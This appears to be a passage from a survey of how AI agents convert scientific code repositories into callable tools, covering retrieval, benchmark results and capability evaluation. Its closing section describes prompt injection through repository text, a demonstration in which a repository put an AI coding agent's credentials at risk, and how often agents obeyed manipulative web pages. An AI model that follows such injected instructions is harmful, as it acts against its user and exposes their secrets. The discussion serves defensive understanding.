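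Once the tools exist, ToolRosella's Planning Agent reads the request and the tool descriptions, splits the task into parts, and chooses a tool for each part and an order for the calls. Its method is related to ReAct, a 2023 approach in which a language model alternates between reasoning in text and acting. After each call, the model reads the result and either continues with the plan or changes it.

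Agents need to be able to revise their plans because later steps often depend on earlier results. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of 1,000 tasks with real MCP servers, about a third involve conditional branching. An agent that chose all its calls at the start would have to guess which branch applied.

Di and colleagues illustrate the planner with a dataset of stroke patients. A user first asked about the overall structure of the data, and ToolRosella ran tools that reduce many variables to a few and plot them. When the user refined the question, the planner switched to models that predict strokes, and then to tools that estimate causes. The user's questions set the order of the analysis, so much of the planning came from the user. The planner may matter less than the tools, because three other agent systems came within about six percentage points of ToolRosella's task success rate when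 they used the same tools.

### Three calls for a protein mutation

Ouyang and colleagues give an example with the tools that Code2MCP made from ESM. A user provides a protein sequence and the mutation Q145G, which means that glycine (G) replaces glutamine (Q) at position 145. The agent makes three calls:

1. `Analyze_sequence` takes the sequence and returns basic properties such as its molecular weight, composition and hydrophobicity.
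2. `Predict_structure` takes the same sequence and predicts the protein's three-dimensional shape. The agent uses a plot of predicted errors to judge how far to trust it.
3. `Predict_variant_effect` locates the mutation on the structure and summarises its likely effects.

The first two calls need only the sequence, so the agent could make them in either order or at the same time. The third needs the structure so that it can show where the mutation is. If the predicted error around position 145 were high, a good planner would change the plan at this point, perhaps by looking for an experimentally measured structure or warning the user.

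The first two tools both delete non-standard letters, which can shift the numbering as well as distort the reported weight. If the sequence has an X at position 50, deleting it moves the glutamine from position 145 to 144, and a different amino acid takes its place. If the agent then gives the third tool the cleaned sequence, or a structure numbered from it, the tool may examine the wrong part of the protein, and all three calls could still report success. A tool can easily check for this using the mutation's name, by stopping unless position 145 contains a Q.

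### Choosing from a large pool

An agent with three tools can read every description, but ToolRosella's evaluation produced 1,580 tools. In *Completeness and Cost of Retrieval Structures for Multi-Tool Requests in LLM Agents*, Zhang (2026) found that the definitions of 257 MCP tools took up 59,278 tokens (the word fragments that models read and providers charge for). At the same length per tool, ToolRosella's full set would take up about 364,000 tokens. Some models have room for this. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, for example, gives that model's limit as one million tokens. But the agent would have to send the definitions again with every step.

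Most systems therefore retrieve a few tools for each request. A common method turns the request and each tool description into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picks the tools whose vectors are closest to the request's. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on 121 tools from five servers. Showing the model only three tools at a time cut token use by 99.6%, with a hit rate of 97.1%.

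Other systems narrow the search by server. According to *MCP-Zero* (2025), an earlier system called RAG-MCP finds the server that best matches the request and gives the model all of that server's tools. This is awkward when a task needs two servers. In MCP-Zero, the model describes the kind of server and the operation it needs, and can ask for more tools as the task proceeds.

A hit usually means that the search found a relevant tool, but a chain needs all of its tools. Zhang therefore measured completeness. If $R(q)$ is the set of tools that request $q$ requires and $L_k(q)$ is the first $k$ tools that the search returns, then

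$$\text{completeness at } k = \frac{\text{number of requests with } R(q) \subseteq L_k(q)}{\text{number of requests}}.$$

The results below are for $k = 16$. AppWorld has 345 requests to simulated everyday apps, and each request typically needs six of 456 functions. MCP-Bench has 103 tasks for the 257 MCP tools.

| Method | How it finds tools | Complete sets, AppWorld | Complete sets, MCP-Bench | Model calls per request |
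|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | Compares the request with each description | 2.0% | 27.2% | 0 |
| Decomposition | A model splits the request, then a vector search runs for each part | 3.5% | 35.9% | 1 |
| MCP-Zero | A model describes the tools it needs, and the search matches servers first | 0% | 24.3% | 1 |
| Graph-of-Skills | Follows links between tools that can use each other's outputs | 9.6% | 24.3% | 0 |
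| AnyTool | A model browses the apps or servers and their tools | 30.1% | 39.8% | 31 to 38 |
| COLT | A search model trained on example requests for the same tools | 32.8% | 58.3% | 0 |

MCP-Zero's score of zero is too low because Zhang had it request all its tools at once, which gave it at most 12 on AppWorld. Its designers meant it to make repeated requests. The MCP-Bench scores may also be too low for every method, because the required tool sets come from the plans behind the tasks and another set might work as well.

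AnyTool's most common failure on AppWorld was to find the function that the request named but miss one that had to run first. This was the main cause in 162 of its 241 incomplete sets. Logging in to an app is a typical prerequisite, but people rarely mention it when they ask an assistant to send a message, so a search based on the wording of the request can easily miss it.

In one test, an agent usually failed a task when even one function it needed was missing. Zhang gave the agent 60 AppWorld tasks, each with the 16 functions COLT had picked for it. The agent completed all 21 tasks for which COLT had picked every function needed, but only two of the other 39. When given exactly the right functions, it completed 26 of those 39, so their difficulty alone does not explain the failures. The agent could not search again for missing functions, and one that could would probably do better.

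All of these methods have difficulty with newly converted repositories. COLT needed between 75 and 90 labelled requests for training, and a new tool has none. Graph-of-Skills could not build its automatic links on MCP-Bench because none of the tools there declares an output schema. Code2MCP and ToolRosella could help by including output schemas in the wrappers they generate, since they already have access to the code at that stage.

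### What retrieval saves

The saving over a whole task is smaller than the 99.6% figure suggests. GPT-5.4's tool search feature gives the model a short list of tools and lets it load a full definition when needed. VentureBeat reported that in OpenAI's own test on 250 MCP-Atlas tasks with 36 servers, tool search reduced total token use by 47% with no loss of accuracy. This total includes the conversation and the tools' results, so it is a better guide to the cost of running an agent.

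Retrieval can even raise costs because of prompt caching. Providers charge less for the opening part of a request if it is identical to that of an earlier one. Tool definitions come near the start, so changing them forces the provider to process everything after them again. Zha, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CacheRouter*, use prices from the AI company DeepSeek, at which a cached token costs about a thirtieth of a new one. If a share $h$ of the input comes from the cache, the cost relative to no caching is

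$$(1-h) + \frac{h}{30}.$$

At these prices, an unchanging tool list of 60,000 tokens costs as much as 2,000 new tokens once the provider has cached it. In a long conversation, showing a different handful of tools at every step could easily cost more.

CacheRouter gives the main model a small, fixed set of common tools, one of which passes requests to a second model. The second model searches the remaining tools, runs one and returns the result, so the main model's tool list never changes. In a 30-turn conversation, 95.2% of the input came from the cache, which reduced the cost of the input to 8.0% of the price without caching. A full list of tools that was also cached would have been a fairer comparison.

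Zha and colleagues argue that retrieval accuracy is not the limiting factor in such systems. Zhang's results are hard to reconcile with this claim, at least for tasks that need several tools. CacheRouter's second model runs one tool per request, so the main model still has to identify each prerequisite.

### Writing code that calls the tools

An agent can also write a short program that makes many calls. Suppose a user wants to know which amino acid would do the most damage at position 145. If the variant tool returned a score, with lower numbers for more harmful changes, the agent could write:

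```python
scores = {}
for aa in "ACDEFGHIKLMNPRSTVWY":
    reply = predict_variant_effect(sequence, f"Q145{aa}")
    scores[aa] = reply["result"]["score"]
print(min(scores, key=scores.get))
```

The program makes 19 calls, but only the final letter enters the model's context. With ordinary tool calls, all 19 results would enter it. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) found that the context grew quickly with each step and often overflowed, which made agents worse at long tasks.

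*From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* compares the two approaches on ten MCP-Bench servers and on tasks that combine two or three servers. Its measures include the number of turns, where a turn is one tool call and the reasoning that follows it. A program can combine many turns into one, but the model then cannot catch a strange result halfway through. For example, the program above would not flag 19 identical scores. Code therefore suits repetitive work with results that are easy to check, while ordinary calls are better when the next step depends on a judgement.

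### Scores with real servers

Agents have become much better at tool use in little more than a year. In August 2025, Luo and colleagues reported that GPT-5, the best model they tested, completed 43.72% of 231 tasks on 11 real MCP servers. On another benchmark, MCP-Atlas, the best model in the original paper was Claude Opus 4.5, with 62.3%. In April 2026, Scale, which runs the benchmark, changed the scoring and allowed more tool calls, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's score to 69.8%. The leaderboard now lists Muse Spark 1.1 at 88.1%, Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.2% and Claude Opus 5 at 85.8%. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the order of these three is uncertain.

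These scores probably overstate how well agents would do with a large set of converted repositories. Each MCP-Atlas task gives the agent only 10 to 25 tools, including all the necessary ones, and many of the servers connect to established services such as GitHub and Notion. An answer also needs only 75% of the available credit to pass, so one of four facts can be wrong.

Scale also published a breakdown of failures, averaged over a set of models that includes much weaker ones. The agent called no tools at all in 36.0% of failures and stopped partway in 25.8%. It gave a tool wrong inputs in 14.2% and drew the wrong conclusion from correct intermediate results in 8.5%. Better wrappers would mainly help the agent avoid wrong inputs.

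### How errors accumulate

If $C_i$ means that step $i$ is correct, the probability that a chain of $n$ steps is entirely correct is

$$P(C_1, \dots, C_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(C_i \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1}).$$

The probability that a chain of calls succeeds is the product of the probabilities that each call is correct, given that all the earlier ones were. If each of these probabilities is 95%, a chain of five calls succeeds 77% of the time, since $0.95^5 \approx 0.774$.

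| Steps | 95% reliable steps | 99% reliable steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 97% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |

Retrying helps a lot, but only with errors that the agent notices. Suppose it notices every failure in the five-step chain and retries each failed call once, with the same 95% chance of success. Each step then works 99.75% of the time and the whole chain 98.8%. If half of the failures look like successes, the chain works only 87.5% of the time. A tool that returns a clear error is therefore much safer in a chain than one that returns a plausible wrong number.

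The same calculation applies to converting repositories into tools. ToolRosella succeeds with 61.5% of repositories, so if failures are independent, it would convert all three repositories for a task that needs three new ones only about 23% of the time ($0.615^3 \approx 0.233$).

The three conversions are unlikely to succeed or fail independently, because most of ToolRosella's first-pass failures came from dependencies or the environment. If three repositories all need a GPU and the machine has none, all three conversions fail. Shared causes like this make it more common for all three to succeed or all three to fail. If the conversions always succeeded or failed together, the task would get all its tools 61.5% of the time.

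Code2MCP's results suggest a more modest effect. Its overall success rate was 64%, so the chance of converting three repositories would be 26.2% if their outcomes were independent. But the rate varied between fields, from 40% in physics to 80% in mathematics, astronomy and linguistics. If all three repositories come from the same randomly chosen field, the average chance of converting all of them rises to 29.0%. This estimate is rough because there were only five repositories per field, and it leaves out causes of success or failure that a particular group of repositories might share.

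Backup repositories make a larger difference. If the agent can try a second suitable repository for each part of the task, and failures are independent, its chance of getting all three tools rises from 23% to 62%. ToolRosella keeps a ranked list of candidates, so it could move on to the next one when a conversion fails. The true chance of completing the task is lower, because a repository counts as converted when any three of its tools work, and those may not include the function the task needs.

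### Faults between tools

Two tools can each work correctly but give a wrong result when chained because they use different units or formats. Suppose one tool measures a glacier's speed in metres per day and another expects metres per year. If the second tool's input schema specifies only "number", it will accept a value 365 times too small. The agent can convert the value only if it knows both units. Dates can also be ambiguous, since 03/04/2026 can mean 4 March or 3 April. Scale includes mismatched dates, units and regional formats among the wrong inputs in MCP-Atlas.

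Calls are also harder to chain when a tool saves its result to a file. Code2MCP's structure tool saves its result under `./predictions` and returns that path. Another tool can open the file only if it runs in the same folder on the same machine. A tool from a different repository will often have its own container, where the path doesn't exist. The agent then has to copy the file across, or the structure tool has to return the file's contents instead of its path.

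Stale state is harder to notice because the next tool receives a valid but outdated input. For example, if a second simulation with Code2MCP's fluid tools fails before it writes any results, the default folder still contains the results of the first. An agent that then calls the plotting tool could plot the wrong flow. The simulation tool also reports success whenever the underlying program finishes without raising an error, without checking for new results. Checking the files' dates would catch most such cases.

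Agents can also accept an early wrong result as fact. In one MCP-Atlas task, an agent must find the abstract of a paper and details of a company's most successful advertising campaign. The model GLM 4.5 found the paper but looked for the campaign in a database about a construction company, then told the user that it could not find the data. GPT-5 found the campaigns in a Notion database. If a later step had needed the campaign details, GLM 4.5 would have continued on the false assumption that no record of them existed. An agent that gets an empty result should check that it searched the right place.

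Comparing the results of several tools is a good way to catch an early error if the tools are independent. In a case study by Di and colleagues, ToolRosella identified a species from a gene sequence and checked whether several retrieval tools gave the same result. But two tools that search copies of the same database will return the same wrong answer for any species mislabelled in it.

### Keeping tools for later tasks

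An agent that stores a converted tool does not have to find, install and repair the repository again, so the 61.5% chance of conversion affects only the first task. If the agent converts all three repositories in the earlier example, the next task that needs them starts with working tools, and its success depends on the planning and the calls.

Storing tools works best when the system also records how it used them. *SEARL* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains small models that write their own tools for mathematics and factual questions. It keeps the tools in a graph, where a link from one tool to another means the first came earlier in a plan. New tools that run successfully become candidates for storage, and the system keeps those from the highest-reward attempts. For each part of a later task, a model compares the plan with the stored descriptions and retrieves the most relevant tools.

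These links could help with the missing prerequisites that Zhang found. If a login tool has preceded a messaging tool in many successful tasks, a search that finds the messaging tool can also return the login tool. But order doesn't prove that one tool depends on another. In the protein example, `Predict_structure` comes after `Analyze_sequence` but doesn't use its result.

A growing collection also needs some way to remove duplicates. SEARL turns the description of each tool $v$ into a vector $\tilde{e}(v)$ of length one and merges a new tool with an existing tool $v'$ if

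$$\tilde{e}(v) \cdot \tilde{e}(v') \geq \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed threshold. This keeps the collection small, but similar descriptions can hide important differences. Two tools that both "calculate the variance of a list" might divide by $n$ and $n-1$. Merging them would leave later tasks with one formula, and the planner would have no sign that the other had ever existed. Running both tools on the same few inputs before merging them would reveal the difference.

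Reuse also spreads mistakes, because an error or security flaw in a stored tool can affect every task that uses it, not just the one it was made for. Stored tools can also stop working when a website moves or a data format changes, so the system should rerun their tests from time to time. If it also records which version of each tool produced each result, users can find and correct the affected answers after someone discovers a fault.

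## How much capability the practice adds

An agent that fails almost every specialised scientific task can complete most of them once it has the right tools. The clearest evidence comes from ToolRosella, but engineers had prepared many of the tools in that experiment. It is much less certain how many tasks an agent can complete when it has to find and convert the software itself.

### ToolRosella's downstream tests

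Di and colleagues tested ToolRosella on scientific tasks from six domains and measured two success rates. Execution success counts any output, right or wrong. Verified success also requires the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to accept the output, with people reviewing ambiguous cases. ToolRosella's verified success rate averaged 84.0%.

The comparison included five other agents. SciToolAgent and ChemCrow, a chemistry agent, rely on tools that people prepared. RepoMaster and OpenAgents work with GitHub repositories directly, and OpenClaw is a general-purpose agent that uses plugins. In 23 of the 35 subdisciplines, the curated tool sets had no suitable tools.

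Di and colleagues then gave ToolRosella's tools to three of these agents without changing the agents' architecture, prompts or method of reasoning. The table gives verified success rates.

| System | All domains, without ToolRosella's tools | All domains, with ToolRosella's tools | 23 subdisciplines outside the curated sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRosella | – | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| RepoMaster | 16.3% | 81.5% | 21.3% |
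| OpenAgents | 22.0% | 82.0% | 16.1% |
| OpenClaw | 1.3% | 77.9% | 1.0% |
| SciToolAgent | – | – | 0.0% |
| ChemCrow | – | – | 0.0% |

In the last column, the other systems worked without ToolRosella's tools. The transfer experiment is the most informative part because a fairly ordinary agent with the same tools did nearly as well as ToolRosella, which shows that ToolRosella's lead came mainly from its tools.

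### What the agents had to work with

ToolRosella automatically converted 75 of the 122 repositories in the tool pool, and engineers completed the rest. Engineers had failed on 12 repositories in the separate conversion test, and Di and colleagues do not explain how the final pool covers all 122. Because the downstream tests start from this finished pool, they measure how useful the tools are and leave out most of the difficulty of acquiring them.

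For a task that needs one new repository, the chance of success is roughly

$$P(\text{find}) \times P(\text{convert} \mid \text{found}) \times P(\text{complete} \mid \text{tools ready}).$$

ToolRosella reports success rates of 61.5% for conversion and 84.0% for task completion. Together, these rates imply that the agent would complete about 52% of such tasks if the search always found a suitable repository, and about 41% if it found one 80% of the time. These are rough estimates, since repositories that are hard to convert may also have harder tasks, and trying a second repository after a failure would raise the completion rate. But they are a better guide than the 84% figure to what ToolRosella could do without engineers.

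The 23 subdisciplines are also a less demanding test than Di and colleagues' label for them, "out-of-distribution", suggests. The label fits the curated agents, SciToolAgent and ChemCrow, which had no tools for these fields, so their scores of zero are unsurprising. ToolRosella did have tools for them, because its pool drew on repositories from all 35 subdisciplines. RepoMaster did slightly better in these fields than it did overall, so there is little sign that the tasks were unusually hard.

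The general agents' poor results are harder to explain. Lyu and colleagues built the OpenAgents baseline to search GitHub and use what it finds. They prompt its main agent to look for another repository if the current one is unsuitable. RepoMaster also has its own search. Both systems can install software in principle, but Di and colleagues do not specify whether the systems could do so in these tests, which language model they ran on, or how much time they had.

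OpenClaw's 1.3% is especially suspicious because a capable agent with a command line and internet access should be able to install a popular scientific package and run a simple analysis more often than that. Di and colleagues attribute the baselines' failures to missing tools, which suggests that OpenClaw either could not install software or did not try. In that case, the experiment compares an agent that has the necessary software with one that does not. The result is still useful, but it does not show that ToolRosella's tools are better than software OpenClaw could have installed itself.

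Di and colleagues published the task set, but their paper doesn't explain how they chose or wrote the tasks. This matters because someone who writes tasks after looking at the 122 repositories will naturally write tasks that those repositories can solve. A stronger test would be to collect requests from scientists first, then build the tools without seeing those requests.

Using a language model as judge adds more uncertainty. ToolRosella's execution success was 81% in physical sciences, 79% in earth and environmental sciences, 84% in biology, 79% in health sciences and 100% in the other two domains, a simple average of 87.2%. If the 84.0% for verified success is also a simple average, the verification step rejected only about one output in 27. The tools may really be that accurate once they run. But a model can easily accept a plausible wrong answer, as with the biomarker tool's p-value,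 so the true success rate could be lower. Neither explanation would account for most of the 60 to 77 points the other agents gained, unless the judge was extremely lenient.

### A solar-cell material tested in the laboratory

One of ToolRosella's case studies ended with a laboratory measurement, so it avoids the problem of a model judging the answer. The task was to design a perovskite, a type of crystal used in solar cells, with less lead and high efficiency. ToolRosella extracted known compositions and results from the literature, generated candidates, removed chemically implausible ones and ranked the rest by predicted performance.

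It chose a tin-lead mixture that would reduce the lead content by 40% to 50%. In the table, efficiency is the share of the energy in sunlight that the cell turns into electricity, and T80 is the time until that efficiency falls to 80% of its original value.

| Measure | Design target | ToolRosella's prediction | Laboratory result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | At least 20% | 16% to 19% | 17% |
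| T80 | More than 1,000 hours | 500 to 800 hours | Not reported |

The material missed the efficiency target by three percentage points. Its predicted lifetime was also well below target, and Di and colleagues report no measured lifetime. ToolRosella had predicted both shortfalls before anyone made the cell, although it estimated that the efficiency could theoretically exceed 22%.

The measured efficiency fell within the predicted range, which is encouraging, but testing one material is not enough to support Di and colleagues' conclusion that the workflow can reliably identify viable materials. The range was also wide enough that a reasonable guess based on similar cells might have been right. Researchers were already studying tin-lead perovskites, so choosing this family was not a discovery. To measure what the tools added, a laboratory would need to make several of ToolRosella's candidates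 and compare them with candidates from a chemist, or from the same model without the tools.

The case shows that converted tools can support a long, real research project, from reading papers to proposing something worth making. The stroke case study is weaker evidence of new capability because its main findings were already known risk factors, such as age and high blood pressure.

### Running a repository without wrapping it

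*RepoMaster* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an agent can gain from better ways of reading a repository, even if it never builds a reusable tool. A large project does not fit in a model's context window, so the system looks for the most important code before the agent begins.

It first maps which Python files import each other and which functions call each other. It then scores each file, or module, $m$:

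$$I(m) = \min\left(\sum_{i=1}^{6} s_i(m),\ 10\right).$$

The six scores $s_i$ measure how central the module is to the project, how complex it is, how often other code uses it, whether it contains telling words such as `main`, how well its authors documented it, and how actively they have edited it. The agent receives the README, summaries of the 20 highest-scoring modules and the source code of ten key classes. It can then follow calls and imports to other files. When an error log is too long, RepoMaster keeps the beginning and the end, where the useful messages usually are.

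Much of the evidence comes from GitTaskBench, whose 54 tasks include restoring photographs, processing speech and analysing physiological signals. Each task comes with a suitable repository, so the benchmark doesn't test search. Five computer science students also checked the repositories and added missing files and information. This makes the tasks fair, but it removes some of the problems an agent would meet on GitHub.

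The table combines results from Wang and colleagues with those from Chen and colleagues, who developed EnvX. It gives the share of tasks passed.

| Model | SWE-agent | OpenHands | EnvX | RepoMaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 14.8% | 33.3% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 12.0% | 26.9% | – | 44.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.5% | 42.6% | 46.3% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.2% | 40.7% | – | 63.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.6% | 48.1% | 51.9% | – |

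With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RepoMaster passed 34 tasks, compared with 22 for OpenHands, and used about 95% fewer tokens. On one task, estimating a person's pose in three dimensions, OpenHands failed after around 140 attempts, while RepoMaster succeeded in fewer than 20.

Which part of RepoMaster was responsible is less clear. With GPT-4o, the full system passed 22 of 54 tasks. Removing the initial analysis or the trimming of long files and logs each lowered that by one, and removing the exploration tools lowered it by three. Without all three, RepoMaster's basic agent passed 13 tasks, still five more than OpenHands, so some of RepoMaster's lead must have come from ordinary differences between the two agents.

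Wang and colleagues also tested the systems on 22 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. RepoMaster's search chose the repositories, and every system received the same ones. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RepoMaster reached the medal threshold in six competitions, while SWE-agent and OpenHands each reached it in one. Some of this success may come from finding especially relevant code, because people often publish their solutions to old competitions. An agent that runs such a solution has gained real capability, but the result would be weak evidence of how it would do on a new problem.

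The researchers who made RepoMaster also worked on GitTaskBench, which is a reason for some caution, though some of their published results are unfavorable to agents. *GitTaskBench* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that steps such as environment setup and resolving dependencies caused more than half of the failures. The original version (2025) also found that agents did better on purely textual tasks than on those with images or other media, and that replacing a person with an agent did not always save money.

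RepoMaster scored 63.0% on GitTaskBench and 16.3% in the ToolRosella tests, but GitTaskBench gave it much more help by supplying a checked repository for every task. ToolRosella's scientific tasks may also have been harder, and the underlying model may have been different. RepoMaster's ability to use unfamiliar software depends heavily on these conditions.

### Agents that build tools as they work

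Alita is a general assistant that starts with very few tools and builds MCP servers from open-source code when it needs them. According to *Phronix* (2026), a paper on a related system, Alita correctly answered 75.15% of questions on its first attempt at GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Many of the questions involve searching the web, reading files and combining several facts.

*Mem2Evolve* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that build tools with agents that do not. GPT-5-Chat with ReAct, which does not build tools, scored 18.47% on GAIA. Alita, which does, scored 72.73%, and Mem2Evolve, which builds tools and keeps notes on what worked, scored 76.31%.

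The totals are not quite comparable, because Mem2Evolve's is the simple average of its scores at GAIA's three levels of difficulty, whereas Alita's weights every question equally. The levels have 53, 86 and 26 questions in the public validation set, for a total of 165. With every question weighted equally, Mem2Evolve scored 80.6% and GPT-5-Chat with ReAct scored 19.4%. The difference in method also suggests that Cheng and colleagues took Alita's result from an earlier publication, in which case the underlying model may have been different.

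The gap between 19% and 73% probably reflects more than the ability to build tools, because a model without good web access will fail many GAIA questions however well it reasons. OpenAI's Deep Research, which can browse the web, scored 67.36%, about five points below Alita. That difference is a more realistic estimate of what Alita's approach adds to an agent with good general tools, although the two systems use different models.

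Alita had little or no advantage on tasks that required less outside software. It solved 21 of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while GPT-5-Chat with ReAct solved 20. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, Alita scored 86.13% and ReAct scored 86.87%. An agent gains most from a new tool when the tool provides information or a calculation it could not otherwise get.

Unlike ToolRosella, which wraps repositories, Yunjue Agent writes its own Python functions. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Yunjue Agent Tech Report*, started it with no tools. When its tools could not handle a question, one part of the system wrote a new function and another used it. After each batch of questions, the system merged similar functions and kept the result for later.

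With Google's Gemini 3 Pro as its main model, Yunjue Agent scored 73.5% on DeepSearchQA, a test of web research, compared with 56.6% for Gemini 3 Pro with web search and a Python interpreter. On FinSearchComp, a test of financial research, the scores were 65.0% and 49.9%. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, was much smaller, from 45.8% to 48.0%. The company that made the system reported these results, and it took most of the baseline scores from other publications.

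Li and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison on 200 questions, using GPT-5 throughout. They compared four versions of Yunjue Agent with an agent that wrote new Python code for each question. The Yunjue Agent versions scored between 47.5% and 51.5%, and the other agent scored 40.0%. Over 99% of Yunjue Agent's tool calls ran successfully, compared with 81.8% for the other agent's code. Yunjue Agent's calls were also shorter, averaging 108 to 188 tokens instead of 518.

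Both agents could write Python, so the advantage came largely from having working functions ready. Li and colleagues suggest that failed code and long error messages filled the model's context and worsened its reasoning. This is plausible and would also explain why the costs per question were similar even though the reusable calls were shorter. But tools did not make up for a weaker model. With GPT-5-mini, Yunjue Agent scored 42.5% on DeepSearchQA, well below Gemini 3 Pro without the system.

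The tools were also quite general. Yunjue Agent needed only 97 of them for all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and it most often used functions for searching the web, fetching pages and evaluating formulas. When it reused these tools on two other benchmarks, it wrote no new tools. Scientific software is likely to be less general, since a tool for predicting protein structures can't be used to study glaciers.

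### The dispute over wrapping

Ouyang and colleagues argue for wrapping repositories as tools because using them directly means repeating the same fragile work for every task. *Phronix* similarly contrasts agents that leave behind only an answer with agents that leave behind tools for the next job.

Yunjue Agent's higher rate of successful calls supports this view, as does the AlphaGenome experiment, in which an agent with wrapped tools did better than Claude Code with the repository. In the ToolRosella tests, three very different agents could all use the same tools, which is good evidence that standard interfaces make tools easy to share.

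A strong coding agent can also work without a wrapper. It can install a repository, read its source code and write a short script for the exact task. It can use any function in the project, not just the handful that a wrapper exposes, and change the code when something does not fit. RepoMaster works this way, and it beat EnvX by 22 tasks to 18 with GPT-4o, the only model that both groups tested. EnvX prepares a reusable agent for each repository, so this result is slight evidence that such preparation does not always help, though the two groups scored the tasks somewhat differently.

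The advantage of preparation also seems to shrink as models improve. EnvX had a large lead over OpenHands with GPT-4o, but led by only two tasks with GPT-4.1 and by two with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These models are all well over a year old, and more recent tests of environment setup gave mixed results. SWE-agent with a newer model slightly outperformed the specialised RepoLaunch with an older one, but Graph2Env clearly outperformed Claude Code. A fixed procedure may therefore still help current agents install repositories, whether or not they go on to write a wrapper.

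Much of the disagreement comes down to how often someone will use the repository. Suppose that getting a working wrapper takes $W$ minutes, including failed attempts. A task then takes $t$ minutes with the tool and $d$ minutes without it. Over $n$ tasks, wrapping saves time if

$$W + nt < nd, \quad \text{or} \quad n > \frac{W}{d-t}.$$

For example, if $W$ is 35 minutes, $d$ is 15 and $t$ is 1, building the wrapper saves time overall by the third task. If the agent keeps the installed environment after the first direct run, later runs might take only 5 minutes. The wrapper would then take nine tasks to save time overall, if we ignore the longer first run. Keeping the environment and a short working script is a sensible compromise that gets much of the benefit without a formal interface.

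A wrapper that many people use can justify careful testing, whereas nobody is likely to check a script that an agent writes for one task. Wrapping also helps more when the calling model is weak, because a fixed set of inputs gives the model fewer ways to go wrong. Running the repository directly is usually better when a strong coding agent has a single unusual task.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the wrapper. The transfer experiment gave agents installed software, working functions and standard interfaces together. A fair test would give two copies of the same agent the same repository in the same working environment. Both would have a command line, but only one would have the wrapped tools. Any difference in their results would come from the interface, and repeating the test with several models would show whether that difference disappears as models improve.

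### Tool access in capability evaluations

A capability evaluation measures what an AI system can do, often to help a developer or government decide which safeguards it needs. The score depends on the system's tools as well as its model. If the evaluator fixes the tools in advance, the score may greatly understate what the same model could do after acquiring specialist software.

OpenClaw is an extreme example. It completed 1.3% of the tasks with one set of tools and 77.9% with another, using the same reasoning method. An evaluator who saw only the first result would conclude that it was almost useless for scientific work. An agent that can search GitHub by itself would probably score somewhere between the two, because it can acquire some of the missing software but will often fail to turn it into working tools.

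A test that lets an agent acquire tools can also give too low a score if it ends too early. Li and colleagues saved Yunjue Agent's tools after it had worked through 10%, 40%, 70% and 100% of Humanity's Last Exam, then tested each set on 200 questions without letting the agent write new tools. Scores rose sharply between the 10% and 40% sets and changed much less after that. The model was not retrained, so an early test would have underestimated the agent only because it had not yet built enough tools. The test questions may have come from the exam the agent used to build its tools, so the improvement on entirely new questions could be smaller.

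*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep what they learn, recommends comparing the updated agent with a frozen copy. Both should work under the same conditions on tasks that neither has seen, and the evaluator should report costs and any tasks that the updated agent now fails. Otherwise an agent can seem to benefit from its tools when the gain really comes from more attempts, more computing time or practice on similar questions.

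The same approach works for acquired software. An evaluator could keep the model, instructions and time limit the same and vary only what the agent can reach:

| Access | What the score estimates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | What the model can do by itself | GPT-5-Chat answering GAIA questions directly |
| Fixed tools | What the agent can do in a product with those tools | SciToolAgent in the ToolRosella tests |
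| A suitable repository | How well the agent can install and use software | GitTaskBench |
| Open search and installation | What the agent can acquire without help | The tasks from Lyu and colleagues that named no repository |
| Tools that people have prepared | What the agent can do with expert help | ToolRosella's transfer experiment |

Which score matters depends on who will use the system. For an agent that works alone, open search and installation is the most relevant condition. If skilled people might use the agent, prepared tools are a realistic test too, since those people could do what ToolRosella's engineers did. An evaluation for a dangerous capability should normally include both conditions. If it tests only the agent working alone, the result may not reflect what the most capable users could do with it.

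Unlike a result with fixed tools, a result with open access also goes out of date as new software appears. Someone may publish a better repository or a ready-made MCP server the following week, and the same model can then do more than it could in the test. If testers recorded which repositories were available and which ones the agent used, they could repeat the test later and see whether a change in the result came from the model or the software.

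## Hostile and vulnerable repositories

An agent that installs unfamiliar software takes on risks that it would largely avoid by using a small, checked set of tools. The code may be malicious or unintentionally insecure, or the repository's text may steer the agent into doing something its user did not want. A check that catches one of these problems often misses the others.

### Malicious code, honest flaws and misleading text

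A hostile repository can contain code that steals passwords or gives an attacker access to the machine. This code may run during installation or only when someone calls a particular function, so a tool can pass all its tests and still be malicious.

A security flaw in code written in good faith does no harm until someone exploits it. For example, the SymPy wrappers that pass text to `sympify` work well until the text contains a command. *EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) mentions CVE-2025-6514, a flaw that let attackers run their own commands and was reachable in an estimated 437,000 environments. A search for malicious intent would not find flaws like these, because the developers meant no harm.

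Text in a repository is a risk because agents read READMEs and comments to find out what to do. An attacker can place instructions in that text for the agent to follow, which is called prompt injection. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN group in which a clean-looking repository exposed Claude Code to such an attack and put credentials at risk.

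How often agents obey hidden instructions depends heavily on the model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw agents on 30 web pages designed to manipulate them. The attack worked once with MiniMax-M2.1 and 16 times with the smaller Qwen3-32B. The test used web pages, not repositories, but an agent reads both as text.

### The FakeGit campaign

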